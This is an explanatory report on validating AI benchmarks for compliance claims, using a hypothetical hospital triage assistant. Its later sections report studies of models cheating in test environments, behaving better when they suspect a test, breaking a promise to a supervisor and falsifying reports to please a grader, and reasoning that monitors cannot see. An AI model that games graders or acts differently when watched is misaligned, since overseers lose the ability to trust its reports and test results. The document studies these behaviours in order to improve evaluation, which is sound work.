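| Under 2% of urgent patients on hospital websites will receive advice to wait | A different criterion | All of the above, and evidence that the test result predicts what happens on the websites |
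| The assistant has sound clinical judgement | A construct | All of the above, and evidence that the score reflects judgement and does not mostly reflect something else, such as memory |

Salaudeen and colleagues demonstrate the method on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which helps support the claim that a high-scoring model can answer questions of that kind. A claim about scientific questions in general would need more evidence, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams, and the GPQA paper contained no such evidence. When Salaudeen and colleagues considered a claim about general reasoning, they could not tell whether the score reflected reasoning or memorised knowledge. The benchmark may support the narrow claim even if the evidence for a broader one is weak.

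Salaudeen and colleagues treat content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity as separate forms, much as editions of the Standards did before 1999. In their framework, the claim determines which forms matter most, which makes it harder to pick whichever form is easiest to show. They also want the burden of proof to rise with the possible harm. In their medical triage example, a claim about reasoning should require stringent conditions and independent replication. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses itself would not have to arrange any replication.

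### How often benchmark designers state and support their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers handle these issues when they publish LLM benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. Screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those for full analysis.

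Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an uncertainty estimate, the triage company could not tell whether 1.8% is meaningfully below 2%.

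Bean and colleagues also show how people can claim too much for a reasonable benchmark. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. GSM8K's designers also described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues advise more clarity wherever the interpretation extends from mathematics problems to logical reasoning.

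The percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, .524 corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time, so reviewers disagreed fairly often. Most of the 445 papers had only one main reviewer. The finding that statistical testing is rare would hold even with considerable disagreement, but the split between agreed and contested definitions might not.

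The sample has gaps too. It stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that need audio or video, papers in specialist journals, and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A hospital's triage test, if published, would probably appear in a medical journal, and a provider's private compliance test would not be published at all. The automatic screening may also have dropped some suitable papers. Bean and colleagues describe how academics design benchmarks, and a company that uses an academic benchmark for compliance should expect to do much of the validation itself.

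### Does human testing theory apply to language models?

Kane, Messick and the committees behind the Standards were all writing about tests of people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a human test to an LLM with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose the questions in a personality test because the answers correlate in a particular way within a population, such as English-speaking adults. An LLM does not belong to that population, so nobody can assume that its answers correlate in the same way.

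Sühr and colleagues' best example is a personality test scored from 1 to 5, on which human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Half the questions run in the opposite direction, so their scores are reversed. A model that strongly agrees with everything gets 5 for "I am outgoing" and, after reversal, 1 for "I am quiet", which averages 3. That score looks like an ordinary person's, although the model has contradicted itself. Sühr and colleagues report that some of the larger models seem to answer this way.

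The objection matters for compliance when a company uses an exam designed for humans. Suppose the triage company reports that its model passed the licensing exam for doctors. A human candidate who passes has also spent years on wards, so the examiners need not test whether the candidate can notice that a patient looks grey. An LLM with the same score has no such experience. The objection is much weaker against the 500 triage cases, because the doctors wrote them for the assistant and the claim is about a failure rate rather than a human trait.

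In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, Lin (2027) accepts most of the objection but draws a different lesson from it. A scale validated on people is not valid for an LLM just because the LLM can fill it in, since a different respondent changes what the score could mean. This principle is already part of human testing theory and is much the same as Standard 1.4. Lin argues that the method of validating tests transfers to LLMs even though the tests themselves do not, and that more ambitious claims require more evidence. Using an LLM to classify text may need only accuracy and reliability, while saying that an LLM simulates anxiety needs evidence about the construct and experimental controls.

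The method has also exposed faults in LLM studies. Researchers had reported that GPT models had human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. According to Lin, many of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg (2025) relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Psychologists have long compared equivalent versions of a test to detect this kind of fault.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because Sühr and colleagues themselves propose the Standards as a possible blueprint for AI testing. Techniques that need a representative sample of test takers will still be awkward to transfer, because it is unclear what that sample would be for LLMs. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. A regulator judging one assistant mainly needs a good sample of cases, so it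 can avoid part of this difficulty.

Researchers also disagree about which theory of validity to transfer to AI testing. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of predicted relations. Kane's approach avoids the requirement, in Borsboom's causal view, that the measured attribute exist. But Freiesleben argues that Kane's approach gives little help in defining a word like "reasoning", which is the purpose of a network.

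Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before they write any test. In an example based on a theory of human abilities, reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, run many models and check whether the correlations match the predictions. If they don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark before the theory.

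The proposal is persuasive for research on capabilities, but it solves only part of the problem for compliance. Reynolds replies that even a well-supported claim about reasoning would not show that the model still performs well in a different product, or that human reviewers will catch its mistakes. Correlations can also fit the theory without showing much about conduct. Reynolds cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave human questionnaires to language models and found that sexism and racism scores rose together, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of .47. That result does not show how the models behaved in matching practical situations. Freiesleben, who also co-wrote the paper that applies Kane to benchmarks, concedes that the network account would benefit from Kane's tradition on questions about the legal or ethical implications of scores.

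The sensible order for a provider, then, is to write Kane's chain first and add a network only if the claim names a trait. If the triage company wants to call its assistant "cautious", it should predict where else that caution will show. For instance, it might predict that the assistant will recommend a doctor more often when a message leaves out the patient's age, and that it will refuse to guess at a drug dose. If those predictions fail, the company can drop the word "cautious" and rely only on the failure rate, which is all its written claim needs.

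## Checking that the test items cover the hazard

The triage company's claim is about urgent complaints on Irish hospital websites, so its 500 cases must represent those complaints. Two of the Standards' rules describe how to show that they do. Standard 1.11 requires the test developer to explain how it specified and produced the items, and to justify the method by reference to the domain they should represent. If frequency or importance affected the choice of items, the developer must explain that too. Standard 1.9 covers the experts whose judgement the developer relies on.

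### Mapping the hazard

The work starts before anybody writes a case. The company lists the situations in which advice to wait could do harm, using sources such as emergency department records. It divides them by condition, kind of user and wording, and notes how often each combination occurs and how bad a missed case would be. Then it decides how many cases each combination needs. A simplified map of the finished test might look like this:

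| Urgent condition | Adult, clear message | Adult, vague message | Parent about child, clear message | Parent about child, vague message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe breathing trouble | 60 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Serious infection | 55 | 25 | 10 | **0** |
| Head injury | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| All others | 150 | 70 | 10 | 2 |

The test has no vague message from a parent whose child has a serious infection, such as "she's not herself and won't take her bottle". Suppose that such messages make up 1% of urgent complaints, and that the measured failure rate of 1.8% holds for the other 99%. If *f* is the failure rate in the empty cell, the overall rate is:

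0.99 × 1.8% + 0.01 × *f*

This exceeds 2% once *f* is above about 22%. The company has no cases in that cell, so it can't rule out a value that high. The cells with two cases are hardly better, since an assistant that fails on half of such messages has a one in four chance of passing both.

The company can write the missing test cases or narrow its claim. Narrowing the claim is awkward because nobody can tell in advance which vague messages involve an infection, so the company would have to exclude children entirely and have the website send parents to a nurse.

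### Asking experts about relevance and coverage

Emergency doctors should then review both the cases and the map. Standard 1.9 requires the company to report how it chose the doctors, their qualifications and training, whether they reached their decisions independently, and how closely they agreed. It matters whether the company measured agreement before or after the doctors discussed the cases, because their opinions are no longer independent after a discussion.

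Test developers often summarise such ratings with a content validity index. Each expert rates an item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item's index is the share of experts who gave it a 3 or 4. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of an assessment system for dementia care, puts the minimum at 0.78 for panels of more than five. *Design and validation of the presenteeism scale in nursing* also corrects the index for chance agreement. With *N* experts, of whom *A* gave a 3 or 4, the correction is:

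chance = *N*! / (*A*! (*N* − *A*)!) × 0.5^*N*

corrected index = (index − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here are four triage cases with invented ratings from six doctors:

| Case | Ratings | Index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tight for an hour | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sudden weakness in one arm | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child with fever and a rash | 4, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
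| Headache after a long flight | 4, 3, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

For the headache case, the probability of chance agreement is 15/64, so the corrected index is (4/6 − 15/64) / (1 − 15/64), or 0.56. The company should rewrite or remove that case. The average index over the four cases is 0.88, above the usual minimum of 0.8. But all six doctors gave a 3 or 4 to only two of the four cases, so a stricter version of the index, the proportion of unanimous items, is 0.50. The company should report both the average and the stricter index.

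A high index is not evidence of coverage, because the doctors rate only the cases they are given. A set of 500 heart attack cases could score a perfect 1.00. The company therefore needs to check coverage separately, ideally by showing the doctors the list of conditions and users before they see any cases and asking what is missing.

### Sampling and weighting

Convenience sampling means taking whatever cases are easily available, such as those in a textbook. Random sampling draws cases by chance from a defined population, and stratified sampling draws them by chance within each part of the map. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of the LLM benchmarks they reviewed and convenience sampling in 39.3%.

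Simple random sampling tends to miss rare emergencies, which is a weakness in a hazard test. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3.2 million contacts with German urgent-care services, of which 5,660 concerned infants aged five to eight weeks. A random sample of 500 contacts would include no such infant about 41% of the time.

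Seidel and colleagues grouped 50,000 randomly chosen contacts by similarity and built one typical case from each group of at least 30, which gave 498 cases. They then added 16 cases from smaller groups that consisted entirely of emergencies, for a total of 514. Each case has a weight equal to the number of contacts in its group, so a tester can estimate how many real patients a mistake would affect. Even with this careful design, none of the 514 cases concerned an infant aged five to eight weeks, and 20 of the 121 recorded symptoms did not appear, though each was rare.

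Weighting test results by how often each type of case occurs in real use can change the verdict. In an earlier example, the assistant failed 14% of the 50 cases about children and 0.4% of the 450 about adults, or 1.8% overall. If children account for a quarter of real urgent complaints, the weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 0.4%, or 3.8%, which is well over the limit.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar adjustment. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate. Multiplying the share not refused in each category by how often such requests occur in a collection of real chats gives about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate. The failure rates differ by a factor of about two, while the estimated exposure differs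 by a factor of about six. The estimate assumes that the test requests are about as hard to refuse as the real ones.

Yu and colleagues also want benchmarks to account for severity. For a claim about a failure rate, it seems better to keep severity out of the weights. A score that counts a missed stroke as ten missed fractures is no longer a rate, so it can't be compared with a 2% limit. Test designers can instead use severity to decide how many cases a rare cell gets and whether that cell needs its own stricter limit.

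### Written, collected and generated items

Doctors who write cases know which details matter and tend to include them. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, tested whether this affects results. They compared 45 clinician-written cases that many earlier studies had used with 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. They drew the posts at random, with quotas for each type of symptom. Two doctors independently rated each post's urgency, then settled their disagreements.

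Twelve symptom-checking apps averaged 68% correct on the patients' posts and 49% on the clinicians' cases. Five LLMs available in late 2023 averaged 68% on the posts and 58% on the cases. The app that came first on the clinicians' cases was joint seventh on the posts. Kopka and colleagues can't say whether wording, the mix of conditions or something else caused the differences. They also warn that their posts may lack rare and atypical cases. The triage company would do well to collect real messages for the common cells and have doctors write cases for the rare ones.

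Language models can produce cases with little effort, but someone has to check them. Seidel and colleagues had a model turn questionnaire answers into prose, then compared 50 of the texts with the 761 answers behind them. They found one invented statement, four misrepresentations and 24 omissions, mostly of the same routine question. That is a low error rate, though an early review by medical experts also found contradictory timelines in some cases. Rewriting in a patient's voice seems riskier. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) told a model to rewrite 60 triage cases this way without adding or removing anything. A doctor judged that eight of the rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them.

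### Answer format, conversations and tools

Those 60 cases came from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which reported that OpenAI's consumer health tool gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies, and that these covered just two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes.

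The original study also made the tool choose a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied this format, using other models. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the four original emergencies, free-text answers did worse. Six models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 17% of answers in the exam format, 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they answered the same messages with a letter.

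All the free-text failures were recommendations to see a doctor that day, which the scorers had to categorise as "within 24–48 hours". All of them would have passed under the triage company's rule. Neither format is simply more accurate, so the company should test in the format its patients will see. If the assistant replies in sentences, a multiple-choice test measures a different behaviour.

Multiple-choice items are also easy to write badly. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a language model to look for flaws that educational testers warn against. It flagged two or more flaws in 43% of the items it checked from ARC, a set of school science questions.

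In the same study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers asked the patient to check or report something and made more urgent advice depend on the result. A test that ends after one reply can't show what the assistant would do with the patient's answer. The company's single messages are adequate if the released assistant also gives only one reply. If it asks questions, the test needs whole conversations, and the facts each patient can reveal need to be fixed in advance.

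If an assistant can act, for example by booking an ambulance, the coverage check needs to include its actions as well as its advice, because it could give the right advice and still send the ambulance to the wrong address. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) shows one way to record coverage for such systems. It lists 45 benchmark entries against ten categories of risk and marks whether each entry tests a risk as a stated aim, touches on it incidentally or leaves it out.

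### Wrong and ambiguous items

Some items are faulty even when the map is good. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. In the 14 benchmarks without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to another 26, so about 11% were faulty. One mathematics problem began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

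This method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flagged questions on which models' results fit poorly with their results on the rest of the test. An expert who reviewed the flagged questions found 16 invalid ones that Vendrow and colleagues had not detected. The technique needs results from many models, so a company with one product would have to run its test cases on other companies' systems too.

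Difficult questions can have higher error rates. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The corrections raised models' scores by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points.

If the limit were 2% and ten of the 500 triage cases actually described minor complaints, an assistant that correctly told those ten patients to wait would fail the test without making a mistake. At least two doctors should therefore judge the urgency of every case independently, and the company should remove or rewrite the cases on which they can't agree.

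### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, and few document their content in the way Standard 1.11 requires. Only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Most are based on single exchanges (143, or 68%), and most use a fixed dataset (186, or 89%). The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but a few coding errors would not explain why so few benchmarks grade severity.

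The AILuminate test, from the industry association MLCommons, is better documented than most. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazard categories and describes acceptable and unacceptable answers for each. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category, divided between direct requests for harmful material and simple tricks to obtain it. Equal numbers make the categories easy to compare but don't reflect how common or serious each hazard is. The expert review was thin, at least for realism. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts, for a total of at most 750 across four languages.

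The triage company could not use a good AILuminate grade to show that its assistant gives accurate health advice. One of the benchmark's categories includes such advice, but Ghosh and colleagues tell raters to check whether it comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is accurate. An assistant could pass even if it told a man with a heart attack to rest, as long as it also suggested that he consult a professional.

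### Systems with no obvious limits

A critic could object that this mapping suits a school syllabus but not an LLM, because people can type anything into one. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance. By their count, only two of the 210 benchmarks could reveal unanticipated kinds of risk.

The objection counts against the claim that a model is safe in general, but less against a claim limited to an intended purpose. The triage company has to list only the urgent complaints that adults in Ireland might bring to a hospital website, not everything a person could type, and hospitals already keep records of those complaints. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't limit a claim about the whole product in this way, but it can make separate claims about named hazards, such as help with making a nerve agent.

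Narrowing the claim does not stop people from using the product in other ways. Someone will write to the triage assistant in Polish or ask about a neighbour, so the company has to decide how the assistant should handle such messages. The map will also go out of date. When a hospital reports an urgent complaint that fits none of the cells, such as a reaction to a new drug, the company should add a cell and write cases for it before it repeats the claim.

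## Checking that the model passes for the right reason

Even if the triage company's 500 cases cover every urgent complaint on its map, the assistant might give the right advice for a reason that won't apply on a hospital website. For example, it may have read the cases during training, or send people to hospital only when a message sounds like an exam question. Two rules in the Standards deal with this. Standard 1.12 requires evidence about how test takers arrive at their answers whenever the interpretation of a score depends on assumptions about that. Standard 1.7 requires anyone who claims that practice and coaching hardly affect a test to document how much the scores change with them.

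The company needs some evidence about how the assistant decides, so Standard 1.12 is relevant even though the company's written claim is only about a failure rate. The Standards accept that there are often several ways to solve a problem and that a tester may care only about the answer. But the extrapolation link in the company's chain depends on whatever produced the right answers on the test also producing them for real patients. If the assistant relies on something that only test cases contain, the link fails.

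### Rival explanations and surface cues

Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, describe how testers have studied the way people arrive at their answers. The team behind a mathematics and reading test for adults in Massachusetts listed rival explanations for the scores: students might be guessing without reading, not trying, or running out of time. The team used response times to reject most of these explanations. In another study, researchers interviewed people about how they had answered a questionnaire on family support. People who lived alone used different mental processes from people who lived with others, so the same score could mean different things in the two groups.

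Studies like these are rare even for human tests. Padilla and Benítez cite a review that found evidence of this kind in only 1.8% of papers on validity.

The rival explanations for a pass are different for an LLM than for a student, and some are more serious. A model may have been trained on most of the internet or drilled on 100,000 practice questions overnight, which no student could do. It can also pick up on regularities in the wording that the people who wrote the test never noticed.

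Reliance on wording is the easiest of these to check. Doctors can write pairs of messages that differ in one important fact. "I twisted my ankle yesterday and it's swollen" might continue "but I can walk on it" or "and now my foot is cold and numb". The second patient needs to go to hospital. An assistant that gives both patients the same advice is ignoring the fact that matters. Other pairs can keep the facts and change the wording, such as by replacing "sudden onset" with "it just came on", and the advice should stay the same.

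### Prior exposure and coaching

If the 500 cases or close copies of them were in the training data, the assistant can repeat remembered answers. Coaching is a milder version of this problem. Training the model on thousands of cases in the style of the test may improve its triage, its performance on that style of case, or both.

The usual check is to compare results on the old cases with results on new ones that nobody has published. Suppose that other doctors write 500 new cases from the same map, and that the assistant fails 20 of them (4%), compared with 9 of the old ones (1.8%). The standard error of the difference is:

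√(0.018 × 0.982 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0106

The gap of 2.2 percentage points is therefore about twice its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new cases might just be harder. On the new ImageNet photographs, for instance, the models kept their ranking, whereas memorisation would probably have hurt some models more than others and changed the ranking.

The company could separate exposure from difficulty by running both sets on a second model whose training ended before the old cases existed. If that model also does worse on the new set, difficulty explains at least part of the gap. But the company doesn't need to know the cause before acting on the result. Its claim is about messages the assistant has never seen, so the 4% is the figure to compare with the 2% limit.

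Standard 1.7 suggests a further experiment in which the company trains one copy of the assistant on practice cases in the style of the test and leaves another copy unchanged. The company then runs both copies on the test and on a set of real patients' messages. If this training reduces failures on the test but not on the real messages, the test is easy to coach for, and the company should say so when it reports the result.

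Hidden cases also lose some of their value each time the company tunes the assistant after looking at the results, so the company should keep some cases back for the final run and write new ones for the next version.

### Evaluation awareness

Some AI models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model can do this, a test of its conduct is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. A driving test has the same weakness because the learner knows the examiner is there. The test can show that the learner is able to drive safely, but it is weaker evidence of how they will drive alone.

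According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell tests from real use, in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 1,000 test and real-use transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

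Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. All the models they compared rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and differences in which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Part of what the usual design counts as test detection may therefore be a reaction to another model's style.

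These figures show what models can do when somebody asks them directly. They don't show whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or acts on the thought. For compliance, the important quantity is the change in behaviour. Let *s* be the share of cases that the assistant treats as a test:

measured failure rate = *s* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the assistant suspects a test in 60% of the cases, and fails 0.5% of those and 3.75% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 1.8%, and the company's product passes. On the hospital website, where the assistant has little reason to suspect a test, the failure rate would be close to 3.75%.

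The company can't find these two rates by sorting its cases by whether the model suspected a test. Textbook cases probably look more like a test and are also easier, so the two groups would differ even if suspicion had no effect. The experimenter has to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that came close to checking whether a model passes for the right reason. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an artificial environment that gave it an obvious opportunity to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other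 models across a wider set of such environments, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had known flaws.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked partly as a hint about what would earn a good mark. Other researchers have changed the model's internal state and left the prompt alone. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing internal patterns linked to test awareness changed how safely models behaved.

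Developers now report some data on evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report that accompanies the model. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, Anthropic's internal readings linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because without that estimate an assessor can't tell whether to adjust a failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point or by five.

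*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing the claim to fit such evidence rather than discarding the test, and suggests using the results of these audits in conformity assessment. Its most immediate priority is a first audit with a leading developer, so the procedure has not yet been shown to work in practice.

### Answering to please the grader

Developers train many LLMs by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its answers will look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

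Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the roles. Both copies then did the same task. The documents set the grader against the leaders because a model that reads only about the grader might assume that its developer wants the same thing.

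In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of training broke it:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
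| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. For these they measured the gap in log-odds, where *p* is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them and the leaders don't, and *q* is the rate when the preferences are reversed:

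gap = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

On the log-odds scale, the gap doesn't look small just because one of the rates is near 0% or 100%. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was paired with the user, the company's leaders or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. That counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just learn better from documents.

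To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model meant to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to that model's training, which is plausible, but the explanation also suits the team because it doesn't fault the method.

The results show that a model's good conduct on a test can depend on its beliefs about the scoring. They don't show that a triage assistant behaves this way, because the o3 versions had no safety training and were never products, and most of the tasks involved computer code. If the triage company's scorers accept any reply that mentions hospital, an assistant that aims to satisfy them might mention it every time and still leave the patient thinking that it is safe to wait. The scoring rule therefore needs its own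 validity evidence.

The experiment is hard to repeat. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (word fragments) of invented text. A company that rents a closed model may not be able to retrain it, in which case the model's developer would have to run the check. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt would be easier, but Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised such descriptions as a test and answered accordingly.

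### Weak elicitation

The Code of Practice has rules on elicitation because poor prompts or tools can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Li and colleagues had 20 questions for asking a model whether a transcript came from a test. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one. Using a fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen for a different model instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.4, but nobody could have known in advance which models the fixed set would suit. Choosing the questions on one part of the data and checking them on the rest is good practice, because the best of thousands of combinations will always look good on the data used to choose it.

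For a dangerous capability, testers should show how the score changes as they add effort. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 25% with suitable software tools and 40% when it is also allowed ten attempts. The score is still rising, so none of these figures is the model's upper limit, and a report that gave only the 10% would greatly understate what the model can do.

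The triage company has the opposite duty. Its claim is about the assistant with its release instructions and settings, so it must not test with a better prompt than patients will get. In general, the direction of the error depends on what the test is for:

| Threat | Test of safe conduct | Test of dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure or coaching | The system looks safer than it is | The model looks more capable than it is |
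| Evaluation awareness | The system usually looks safer, but may look worse if the model decides that nothing real is at stake | The model looks less capable if it holds back |
| Answering to please the grader | The system looks safer wherever the scoring rule differs from the real aim | The error depends on what the model thinks the grader wants |
| Weak elicitation | The system usually looks worse than it is | The model looks less capable than it is |

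A provider has a commercial reason to look for test errors that make its system look worse than it is. An outside assessor should therefore concentrate on errors that make it look better, including weak elicitation in tests of dangerous capability.

### Written reasoning, internal activations and matched items

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the nearest equivalent to interviewing a human test taker. This takes little effort and sometimes reveals a serious problem, as it would if the triage assistant wrote "this looks like a benchmark question, so I should recommend hospital".

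Written reasoning that doesn't mention graders is much weaker evidence. On the tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal grader-pleasing, the two o3 versions wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without writing about graders. Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

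Researchers can instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used activations to uncover reasoning that did not appear in a model's output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means trying to get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be welcome.

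*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. One language model describes the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a description can read well and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

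Anthropic's interpretability team is cautious about relying on such tools. In the December 2026 statement, Lindsey explains that the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. An assessor should therefore not accept an interpretability result that shows no problem as proof that a model passed for the right reason. Many providers couldn't supply such a result anyway, because they rent a closed model and have no access to its activations.

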